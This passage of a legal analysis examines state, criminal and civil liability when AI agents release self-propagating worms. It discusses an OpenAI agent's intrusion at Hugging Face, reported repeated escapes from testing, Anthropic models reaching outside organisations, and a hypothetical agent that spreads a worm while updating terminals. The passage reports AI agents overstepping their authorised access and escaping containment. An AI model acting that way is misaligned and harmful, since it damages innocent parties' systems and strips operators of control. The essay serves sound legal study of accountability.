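It is less clear whether a government must act on a risk before anything happens. Ireland does not expect states to monitor everything on their networks, but would require reasonable steps if a state is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to carry out harmful cyber activities. That covers an extortion gang preparing a worm, but not obviously an agent releasing one unprompted, since nobody intends the release. A broader view in Just Security includes harm from an agent's malfunction, which makes more sense if the duty is meant to protect other states.

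Governments can no longer call the general risk unforeseeable. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it expected incidents like this to become more common, and cited British government tests showing that its models could sustain long cyber operations. Cameron argues that such statements will make the next incident look much more foreseeable. Under the Tallinn experts' reading, however, the duty to act arises only when a state knows that a particular laboratory's agents are spreading through foreign computers, not when it knows only that agents sometimes break out of tests.

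### The states that deny the duty

Most states that have published a position consider due diligence binding in cyberspace, as do the European Union and the African Union. The Netherlands, in a letter that CCDCOE quotes, calls it an obligation in its own right. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand don't accept that due diligence is customary law for cyber operations, and would treat the corresponding UN norm as voluntary.

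This disagreement seriously weakens the duty as a limit on AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, so a frontier laboratory's agent is perhaps most likely to escape in the United States, which denies the duty. A victim could still rely on the Corfu Channel judgment and argue that a general rule needs no special cyber version. That argument is good, but a government that rejects it is unlikely to let a court decide.

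During an armed conflict, states have a separate duty under the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for international humanitarian law. Chatham House explains that a state must not encourage private hackers to break that law, and must do what is necessary to suppress violations by people under its authority. A government that urges volunteers to send AI agents against enemy hospitals breaches this duty even if it gives them no specific instructions.

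### What a state hosting a frontier laboratory must do

Under the least demanding version of due diligence, the host government's duty begins when it learns that an agent's worm is harming other countries. One national position in CCDCOE's collection mentions warning victims, sharing data, investigating, prosecuting and accepting help, though Germany and other states have not drawn up a fixed list of measures. If the worm depends on the laboratory's computers, the obvious first step is to make sure the laboratory switches them off. The government should also tell affected states which flaws the worm uses so they can patch them.

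How much a state must do depends on its capacity, and the United States has shown considerable capacity. According to Cameron, in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The controls concerned access rather than an escaped agent, but a government that can cause such a shutdown will find it hard to claim that it had no feasible way to intervene.

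Under the wider view of due diligence, the host state must also prepare for an escape. A government can't react to an escape it never hears about, so it would need a way for laboratories to report one quickly, staff who can understand the report, and foreign contacts to pass it to. It would not have to inspect every experiment, and an escape would not prove a breach if the government had taken reasonable precautions and acted promptly.

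If the worm runs its model on captured machines, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, the duty then falls on every state where those machines are. The African Union's position covers operations that pass through a state's territory as well as those that start there. A government that receives a list of infected servers in its country and does nothing could therefore breach the duty, even if neither the laboratory nor the agent's user has any connection with that country.

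### What a victim state may do

A victim state can always respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. These require no finding that anyone broke international law, so the state can use them while the evidence is incomplete.

Countermeasures go further. They are normally unlawful acts, such as disabling a server in another country, that the law allows in response to that country's own breach. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state stop the breach and repair the harm. The victim state acts at its own risk, so a government that had blamed a foreign state for the Hugging Face intrusion and disabled that state's servers would itself have broken the law.

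When a private agent releases the worm, the victim state could justify a countermeasure only if the host state had breached its duty of due diligence. France and Switzerland explicitly accept this basis for countermeasures, according to Chatham House. A state that denies the duty exists would presumably consider the same response an unlawful attack. Lawyers also disagree about whether the victim may act directly against the private operator's computers or only against the host state's interests.

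Necessity suits a fast-moving worm better, because the victim need not show that any state was responsible. A state may plead necessity if its action is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Suppose a worm controlled by a model on a rented server abroad is shutting down a country's hospitals. If the host government doesn't answer and nothing else can stop the worm, disabling that server could be justified. Several European states, the European Union and Japan accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations.

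Releasing a second worm to stop the first would be much harder to justify, because it would enter computers in many countries that had done nothing wrong and might do damage of its own. The Corfu Channel case also weighs against it. After the explosions, Britain swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, and the ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the original harm.

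Force is lawful only in self-defence against an armed attack, and few worms would amount to one. Most of the Tallinn experts would allow a victim to use force on the territory of a state that is unwilling or unable to stop a private group's armed attack. CCDCOE quotes France rejecting this view. Self-defence would be an especially poor justification if an AI agent released the worm unprompted, because the company responsible would normally want to stop the worm as much as the victim does.

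Victims can also turn to international institutions, but these are slow and depend on consent or political agreement. The UN Security Council has never adopted a resolution specifically on malicious cyber operations. In 2022, China and Russia vetoed an American draft that described North Korean hacking in detail. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and no state has yet brought it a dispute about a cyber operation.

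## Who can be prosecuted when an AI agent releases a worm?

Prosecutors can charge a person who tells an AI agent to release a worm much as they would charge someone who wrote the worm by hand. If the agent releases the worm unprompted, there may be nobody to charge, because hacking offences generally require a person who intended to access someone else's computer. A US appeals court explained that requirement in the case of Robert Morris, whose worm spread across the early internet in 1988.

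### The Morris case

Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University who wanted to show how weak the security of computer networks was. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm got in through flaws in an email program and a program for looking up users, a feature that let users of one machine onto another without a password, and password guessing.

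Morris didn't want the worm to disrupt anything. He designed it to use little computing time and to avoid machines it had already infected. He weakened that check only because other programmers could otherwise have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had a copy. The worm reinfected machines much faster than he had expected, and it crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

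The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and so causes damage and a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed, because the 1984 version had repeated the mental element before the words about damage and Congress removed the repetition in 1986. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only that Morris intended the unauthorised access, and he had meant the worm to enter computers where he had no account. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

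This reasoning helps prosecutors when a worm does more damage than anyone planned, which could easily happen if a model steers it. But it also protects people who never meant to enter another computer. In the Senate report the court relied on, the committee said it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

### Three mental elements

Congress has since divided the damage offence into three. All three were already in the U.S. Code (1997), and they remain in section 1030(a)(5) of the present Code.

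| Offence | What the person must intend or know | Mental element for the damage | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional damage (A) | Knowingly causes the transmission of code or a command | Intent | 10 years, or life if the person knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
| Reckless damage (B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years |
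| Damage after intentional access (C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

The ten-year and five-year terms apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as a loss of $5,000 or a threat to public health. The January 2007 version of the statute, preserved in the U.S. Code's *18 USC 1030*, required prosecutors to prove such a harm to get any conviction. Congress rewrote the penalties in 2008, and the list now includes damage to ten or more computers within a year, so a worm that costs each victim a few dollars can still lead to a long sentence.

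"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Traffic like the Slammer worm's would qualify, and a worm that only copies itself arguably impairs the integrity of each machine it enters. If a worm only reads files, prosecutors can charge the separate offence of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information.

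Someone who repeated Morris's experiment today would probably be charged with reckless damage, because Morris deliberately weakened the worm's limit on copies. If a jury thought this was only a miscalculation, the one-year offence would still apply.

### A user who orders a worm

The extortion gang that tells its agent to lock dental practices' files intends the damage, so it commits the most serious of the three offences. It makes little difference that the agent chose to use a worm, because the offence covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of code. Another federal statute punishes anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had performed it themselves, even if whoever performed it is innocent. Gang members may also be guilty of extortion and conspiracy. They could face life in prison if the worm reaches a hospital and they recklessly cause a patient's death.

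The CFAA's exemption for lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity covers American agencies but not foreign officials. American prosecutors were therefore able to charge a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya. But neither country has handed over its suspects, and a prosecution for a state-directed release will usually not get past the charges.

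### A company that tests an agent with reduced safeguards

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the American law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that prosecutors could treat the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion as reckless damage. On this theory, a company disregards a known risk if it disables a highly capable model's safeguards, tells it to find and exploit flaws, and gives it even restricted internet access. The alert acknowledges that no court has ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models.

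There is a good deal of evidence for recklessness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. This is a poor answer to a charge of recklessness, because it would be hard for OpenAI to overlook a risk that the whole industry knows about, though it may be a fair complaint about being singled out.

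The theory's weakness is the access requirement. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, requires proof that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any access to Hugging Face. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden for reasons like this.

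The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't fill the gap, because both involved intentional access. Morris meant the worm to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a carmaker meant to access a customer's car when it sent a software update, though it didn't intend the damage the update caused.

Prosecutors could try to attribute the agent's own aims to the company. American companies can be guilty of crimes their employees commit at work for the company's benefit, and Newman (2026), in *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees*, reports a suggestion that agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, could be relevant. But agents under that law have always been human. An employee can intend a crime and go to prison for it, but a court would have to decide whether software can intend anything before attributing that intention to the company.

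Prosecutors could also rely on wilful blindness. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if that person believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. This doctrine might cover a laboratory that suspected its agents were inside other networks and switched off the logs. It would not cover a laboratory that carelessly misunderstood an alert it had investigated.

If staff learn that their agents are inside another company's network and let the test continue, a jury could find that they intended the access from then on. But OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. A case against Anthropic would be weaker still. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for its models' intrusions into three organisations, and the models had been told in their instructions that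 they had no internet access.

A security executive whom Tucker interviewed compared such companies to a tiger's owner who fails to lock its cage. The comparison suits a negligence claim but is poorly suited to the CFAA, which would punish a company only if it intended its AI agent to get into someone else's computer.

### A user whose agent acts unasked

The logistics company's warehouse manager has an even stronger defence. The manager asked for an update to the company's own terminals, which the agent had permission to access, and did not know that the script would cross into a customer's network. None of the three damage offences applies, however much the customer loses.

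The manager could lose this protection by letting the agent continue. Suppose the agent reports that it has updated 3,900 terminals and 60 of the customer's machines, and asks whether to go on. Approving without reading the report is careless, but if the manager reads it and approves because the job is nearly finished, any further access to the customer's machines is intentional.

### The executive order and the investigations

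On 2 June 2026, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section explicitly includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

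The order changes priorities but not the offences, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2026) points out in an analysis of the same title. A president cannot remove the requirement of intentional access from a statute. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they write that companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". Prosecutors may be more willing to bring a difficult case, but they must still prove the same things. The words "utilizes" and "employing" also fit the extortion gang much better than a company whose agents escaped.

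The known investigations of OpenAI have mostly concerned consumer protection and corporate conduct:

- **Federal authorities:** the FBI declined to comment in July, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports in late September that a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.
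- **Congress:** Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", as Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.
- **State attorneys general:** fifteen of them told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law, and California issued another and then sued on 16 November.

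California's suit is civil, so nobody can go to prison over it. It could still help a prosecutor by uncovering internal records of what OpenAI's staff knew. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), and no charge has become public since. Mills also reports that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". The senators would have had less reason to propose the bill if existing law clearly covered the companies.

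### Britain and the cybercrime treaties

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Section 3 sets a maximum of ten years in prison for unauthorised acts committed with intent to impair a computer, or with recklessness about impairing one. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security, with a maximum of life in the gravest cases. Neither offence requires the person to have had a particular computer in mind, so both can apply to worms. But both require the person to know at the time that the act is unauthorised, and a company that wrongly believes its agents are confined to its own machines does not know this.

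In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the British law firm Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility for autonomous systems to remain with the organisations that develop, deploy or control them. That is probably right about compensation and regulation, but an organisation can be responsible in this broad sense without having the knowledge that a criminal charge requires.

The main treaties are the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) and the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The General Assembly adopted the UN convention in December 2024, and it takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. Both treaties set minimum standards that states must write into their own criminal law, so a state may go further and punish recklessness.

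| Law | Unauthorised access | Damage | Making or supplying malicious tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional | Intentional, reckless or neither, with different penalties | No general offence, but a crime to traffic in passwords with intent to defraud |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Intentional, knowing that it is unauthorised | Intentional or reckless, knowing that the act is unauthorised | A crime to make a tool intending criminal use, or to supply one believing that such use is likely |
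| Budapest Convention | Intentional | Intentional | A crime if the tool's primary purpose is criminal and the person intends such use |
| UN convention | Intentional | Intentional | Much the same as Budapest |

The offences on tools could cover people who supply an agent but never release a worm. Someone who sells criminals an agent built to spread ransomware would be guilty under the British law and both treaties. The treaty offences do not cover a developer that publishes a general-purpose model, because such a model is not primarily a hacking tool. The British offence of supplying a tool is wider and might apply, since the developer might well believe that some of a million users will commit crimes with the model. But under their guidance, English prosecutors should consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses, as a general-purpose model does, so a charge is unlikely.

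Both treaties protect authorised testing. Guan and colleagues built their worm for research on a closed network, so they lacked the criminal intent the offence requires. The United States joined the Budapest Convention with a reservation about tools designed to damage data or systems, which helps explain why US law has no general offence of this kind.

The Budapest Convention also requires states to hold companies liable when a manager's poor supervision makes an offence possible, but only if "a natural person", meaning a human being, commits the offence under the company's authority and for its benefit. This covers a company that fails to supervise an employee who hacks a rival, but probably not one that fails to supervise an AI agent. States could close this gap in their own law without amending the treaty.

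### War crimes

Not every breach of international humanitarian law (IHL) is a war crime. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which applies a treaty called the Rome Statute, can try only individuals, not states, companies or software. Under Article 30, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as the destruction of a hospital's computers, they must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the Bemba case in 2009, ICC judges held that being aware of a risk is not enough.

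An officer who tells an agent to attack civilian hospitals with a worm can be guilty of intentionally directing an attack against civilian objects, just as if the officer had ordered an air strike. Disproportionate attacks are harder to prosecute. In a war between states, launching one is a war crime only if the attacker knows it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. The proportionality rule in international humanitarian law requires neither that knowledge nor a clear excess.

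If the planners of the fuel-depot attack think there is a 10% chance that their worm will grow out of control and disable more than a hundred thousand civilian machines, releasing it may well be unlawful. But they are probably not war criminals under the Rome Statute, because they do not know that this will happen. Other courts may be stricter. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, and a national court could apply that standard if its own law allowed it.

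Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible if all of these conditions are met:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or about to do so.
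- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Article 28 can hold commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, a standard close to negligence. If an operator secretly tells an agent to attack a hospital and the commander ignores obvious warnings, both can be guilty. But if an agent releases a worm unprompted, no member of the forces has committed a crime, because nobody had the required intent. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander isn't liable under Article 28, however poor the supervision was.

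A commander who redeploys an agent after it has accidentally released a worm knows there is a risk of another. If the agent has released several in similar conditions, a prosecutor could argue that the commander knew another would follow in the ordinary course of events, and could charge the commander directly without using Article 28.

The ICC prosecutor's office published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes in December 2025. It applies the Rome Statute to crimes that people commit or assist by cyber means, and leaves ordinary cybercrime to national courts. The policy makes an investigation of a destructive military worm more likely, but it does not bind the judges and cannot lower the mental element required by Article 30. The case would also have to be grave enough for the court, so a few hours of disruption would not qualify.

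### When nobody is guilty

Suppose the warehouse worm spreads from the customer's network to a hospital abroad, where it shuts down monitoring equipment and a patient dies. The manager did not intend any unauthorised access. No employee committed an offence that a court could attribute to the company. The developer supplied a general-purpose model without any criminal purpose. The release had no connection with an armed conflict, so IHL does not apply.

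Homicide law is the best remaining possibility, because it does not always require an intention to do wrong. In England, a person can be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, and a company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if senior managers organised its work very badly. But the manager can be personally guilty only if a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death, and few people would foresee that from an update to warehouse terminals. Neither offence would apply if nobody had died.

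This outcome can be defended, because criminal law does not usually punish people for accidents, and ordinary software bugs also cause serious harm without anyone going to prison. A manager who took reasonable care does not deserve a conviction just because the harm was great. This defence is much less persuasive for a company that had seen its agents escape repeatedly and kept testing them in the same way. Morris was guilty because he meant to enter other people's computers. Such a company may be more blameworthy than he was and still not be guilty, because it had no such intent.

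The gap could also help guilty people. A gang member could give an agent a vague instruction, delete the record of it and blame the agent for the worm. A jury can infer intent from other evidence, such as a ransom payment or an earlier conversation, but this defence will become more believable as genuine accidents become more common.

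## Who pays for the damage?

A business that loses money to an accidental worm may well have to bear the loss itself or claim it from its own insurer. It can bring several kinds of lawsuit, but each has a weakness, and civil law generally protects people and property much better than it protects profits.

Suppose the logistics company's update script escapes through its customer's network and infects 1,000 other firms. Each firm spends $15,000 on rebuilding its computers and loses $35,000 in sales while they are down, so the total loss is $50 million. Nobody is injured and no hardware breaks. None of the firms has a contract with the logistics company or with the developer of the model behind its agent, and they want to sue both.

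The Trump administration is relying on claims like this to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But few precedents settle how careful AI companies have to be, or which company should pay, the one that designs a model or the one that deploys it.

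### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the firms must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. California's general rule, as described in a legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025), makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A defendant can owe a duty to strangers, just as a driver owes one to every pedestrian on the road.

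The firms could argue that the logistics company was careless because it gave its agent stored passwords and left a shared connection open while the agent worked. To show that the developer was careless, they would have to identify a safeguard or test that a reasonable developer would have used. They would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is easier than it was a year ago. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo suggests that OpenAI could have relied on the lack of precedent if Hugging Face had sued, but that later defendants cannot. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not sue for now, so no court has ruled on the question.

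The defendants may argue that the agent's decision to write a worm broke the chain of causation, as a free and deliberate act by another person sometimes does. If a thief steals a car and runs somebody over, for example, the car's owner is usually not liable. But the law does not treat an agent as a person, so its choice looks more like the behavior of the defendant's tool. The defendants would do better to argue that a firm hit by the worm contributed to its own loss. A firm that lost $50,000 would typically receive $40,000 if a jury found it 20% at fault for keeping a default password.

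The claim is most likely to fail because of the type of loss. Courts in the United States and England generally refuse compensation in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In 2015 a leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed them. The same problem arises with a worm, since the customers and suppliers of every infected firm lose money too.

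The 1,000 firms would reply that the worm damaged their computers, which are property. If a court agrees, each firm can claim the full $50,000, because the lost sales followed from the damage. Otherwise the firms may get nothing. American judges have disagreed on similar questions. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that computers that had lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage, although their parts still worked. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither ruling settles a negligence claim.

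In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. The ruling is encouraging for firms harmed by self-propagating code, but Delta was CrowdStrike's customer, and a court may be less willing to help a firm that had no dealings with whoever released the code.

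### What AB 316 changes

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. If California law governs the claim, the rule covers both the logistics company and the developer.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the law's prohibition narrow, which is more accurate than the description of the law as a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). Firms that sue must still prove a duty, carelessness, causation and a legally recognized loss. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and how far other people were at fault.

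That leaves the defendants considerable room to contest liability. The logistics company can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent did it, but it can use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to turn a software update into a worm. AB 316 is useful because it stops a court from treating the agent's autonomy as a complete defense. It doesn't address pure economic loss, where the firms' claim is weakest.

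### Suing under the hacking statute

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue, normally if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. The statute defines loss to include the cost of restoring a system and revenue lost because of an interruption in service, so all $50,000 counts and the firms do not have to argue about whether data is property.

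But the firms can sue only over a violation of the statute, so they face the same problem as a prosecutor, because nobody at the logistics company intended to access their computers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could bring civil claims based on recklessness or foreseeability. The lower standard of proof in civil cases would help the firms with disputed facts, but they would still have to show intent. Section 1030(g) also rules out claims for negligent software design, which makes it even harder to sue the developer.

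Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would change this. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two new grounds of liability. An agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The logistics company would probably still not be liable, because its manager knew nothing of the worm. The developer might be, since developers now routinely measure their models' hacking ability.

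### Product liability

Under product liability, the firms would not have to prove carelessness. They could argue that a model is defective if it writes worms when asked for an update. In the United States, they would first have to show that a model is a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains that courts are unsure about this and that developers exploit the doubt. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would settle the question by applying product liability law to AI systems. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a company that deploys a system might also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Even then, American product liability law also limits claims for economic loss, so the firms would again have to argue that the worm damaged their property.

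The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. The new directive counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If a company fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features after release, which could matter a great deal for an agent that writes its own tools.

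None of this helps the 1,000 firms, because only human beings can claim under the directive. It also limits the losses they can claim.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses the data for work |
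| Lost sales with no other damage | No |
| Any loss suffered by a company | No |

If the worm wiped a self-employed plumber's laptop, the plumber could claim for family photographs but not for customer records. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped companies by making fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European firms therefore depend on national law, which varies widely. Germany's general rule on negligence protects property but not profits as such,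 while French courts are more willing to compensate economic loss.

### Treating an agent like an employee

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks a company should be liable for its AI agent's actions as it is for an employee's. An employer must normally pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. According to eNCA, Weil argues that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its staff had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats the same act by an agent very differently.

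Comparing the agent to an employee helps the 1,000 firms. Employers are liable even when employees do their assigned work in a forbidden way, and the agent wrote the worm to finish the update. The firms would not have to prove that the logistics company was careless or argue over which precautions it should have taken. This liability also gives companies a reason to invest in precautions that no court would think to require.

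Some writers believe the law already works like this. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* calls it "not in serious dispute" that an agent's actions belong to its owner. Weil disagrees, warning in Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Weil has the better case for accidental releases. The actuaries cite a California court's decision to allow a discrimination claim against Workday, a maker of recruitment software. But Workday's customers had chosen to use the software for the task that led to the claim, whereas the logistics company never gave its agent the job of entering other firms' computers.

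Adopting Weil's rule would raise two further problems. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and many wrongs depend on what the employee intended. A forum essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes asking whether the AI had the necessary intent, even if no human did. Law professor Matthew Tokson, quoted by eNCA, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything nonhuman. Courts could avoid the issue by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it knowingly.

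The other problem is deciding who the employer is. The logistics company gave the agent its task and could have stopped it, while the developer shaped how it behaved. When one business lends a worker to another, courts often look at who controlled the work at the time, which suggests that the logistics company is the employer. But if it has $5 million of insurance and few other assets, each victim would receive only about $5,000.

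### Dangerous activities and the bills in Congress

Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. American courts usually ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model law for US states, would put the development and release of frontier AI models in this category. It would also void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability.

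The classification is plausible for a laboratory that tests a hacking agent with its safeguards off. It fits the warehouse poorly, because updating software is an everyday activity and the risk of physical harm was small. The 1,000 firms would therefore need a statute with a broader definition.

Two draft bills in Congress would expand developers' liability to third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft SAFE AI Act would similarly make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The warehouse worm fits that description well, though the final text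 may not cover lost sales. The bill's sponsors also want it to be "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, so states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Both drafts make developers pay, since they have more money than most of their customers and can change the model for everyone. Users may then have less reason to be careful. A developer that had to pay for the warehouse worm could reasonably object that it wasn't the one that left the shared connection open, though its contract might let it recover part of the money from the logistics company.

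### Objections to strict liability

Developers object that strict liability would slow useful work, and there is a good economic argument for this. A developer keeps only part of the value its model creates, so if it must pay for all the harm, it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Some legislators would therefore reduce liability in return for openness. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) reports on a Senate bill that would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclose how they train their models. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) contains a similar bargain for developers that publish a safety protocol and do not cause harm intentionally or recklessly.

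These shields seem a bad deal for the victims of a worm. Publishing a protocol does not repair their computers, and the 1,000 firms get no special benefit from the model that would justify making them subsidise it. Legislators who want to encourage AI development could fund it openly instead.

Open-weight developers have a stronger objection to strict liability, because once they publish a model they can't monitor its users, correct its faults or withdraw it, and somebody else may remove its safeguards. They may also earn nothing from the user who causes the harm. Supporters of strict liability can answer that a developer who can't recall a model should be more careful before releasing it. That is fair for dangers that testing would have revealed, but less fair when a stranger has retrained the model to build worms. An American strict liability rule might also have little effect on foreign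 developers whose assets American courts can't reach.

Some damage would exceed any defendant's assets. Halstead and Righetti's worst-case worm would cost up to $150 billion, and a company that would go bankrupt long before paying that much has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond what it can pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes compulsory insurance and extra damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes. Suppose the release that cost $50 million had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer could never have paid more than $20 billion. The expected unpaid harm is 1% of the remaining $80 billion, or $800 million. Under his proposal, a court would add roughly that sum to the award.

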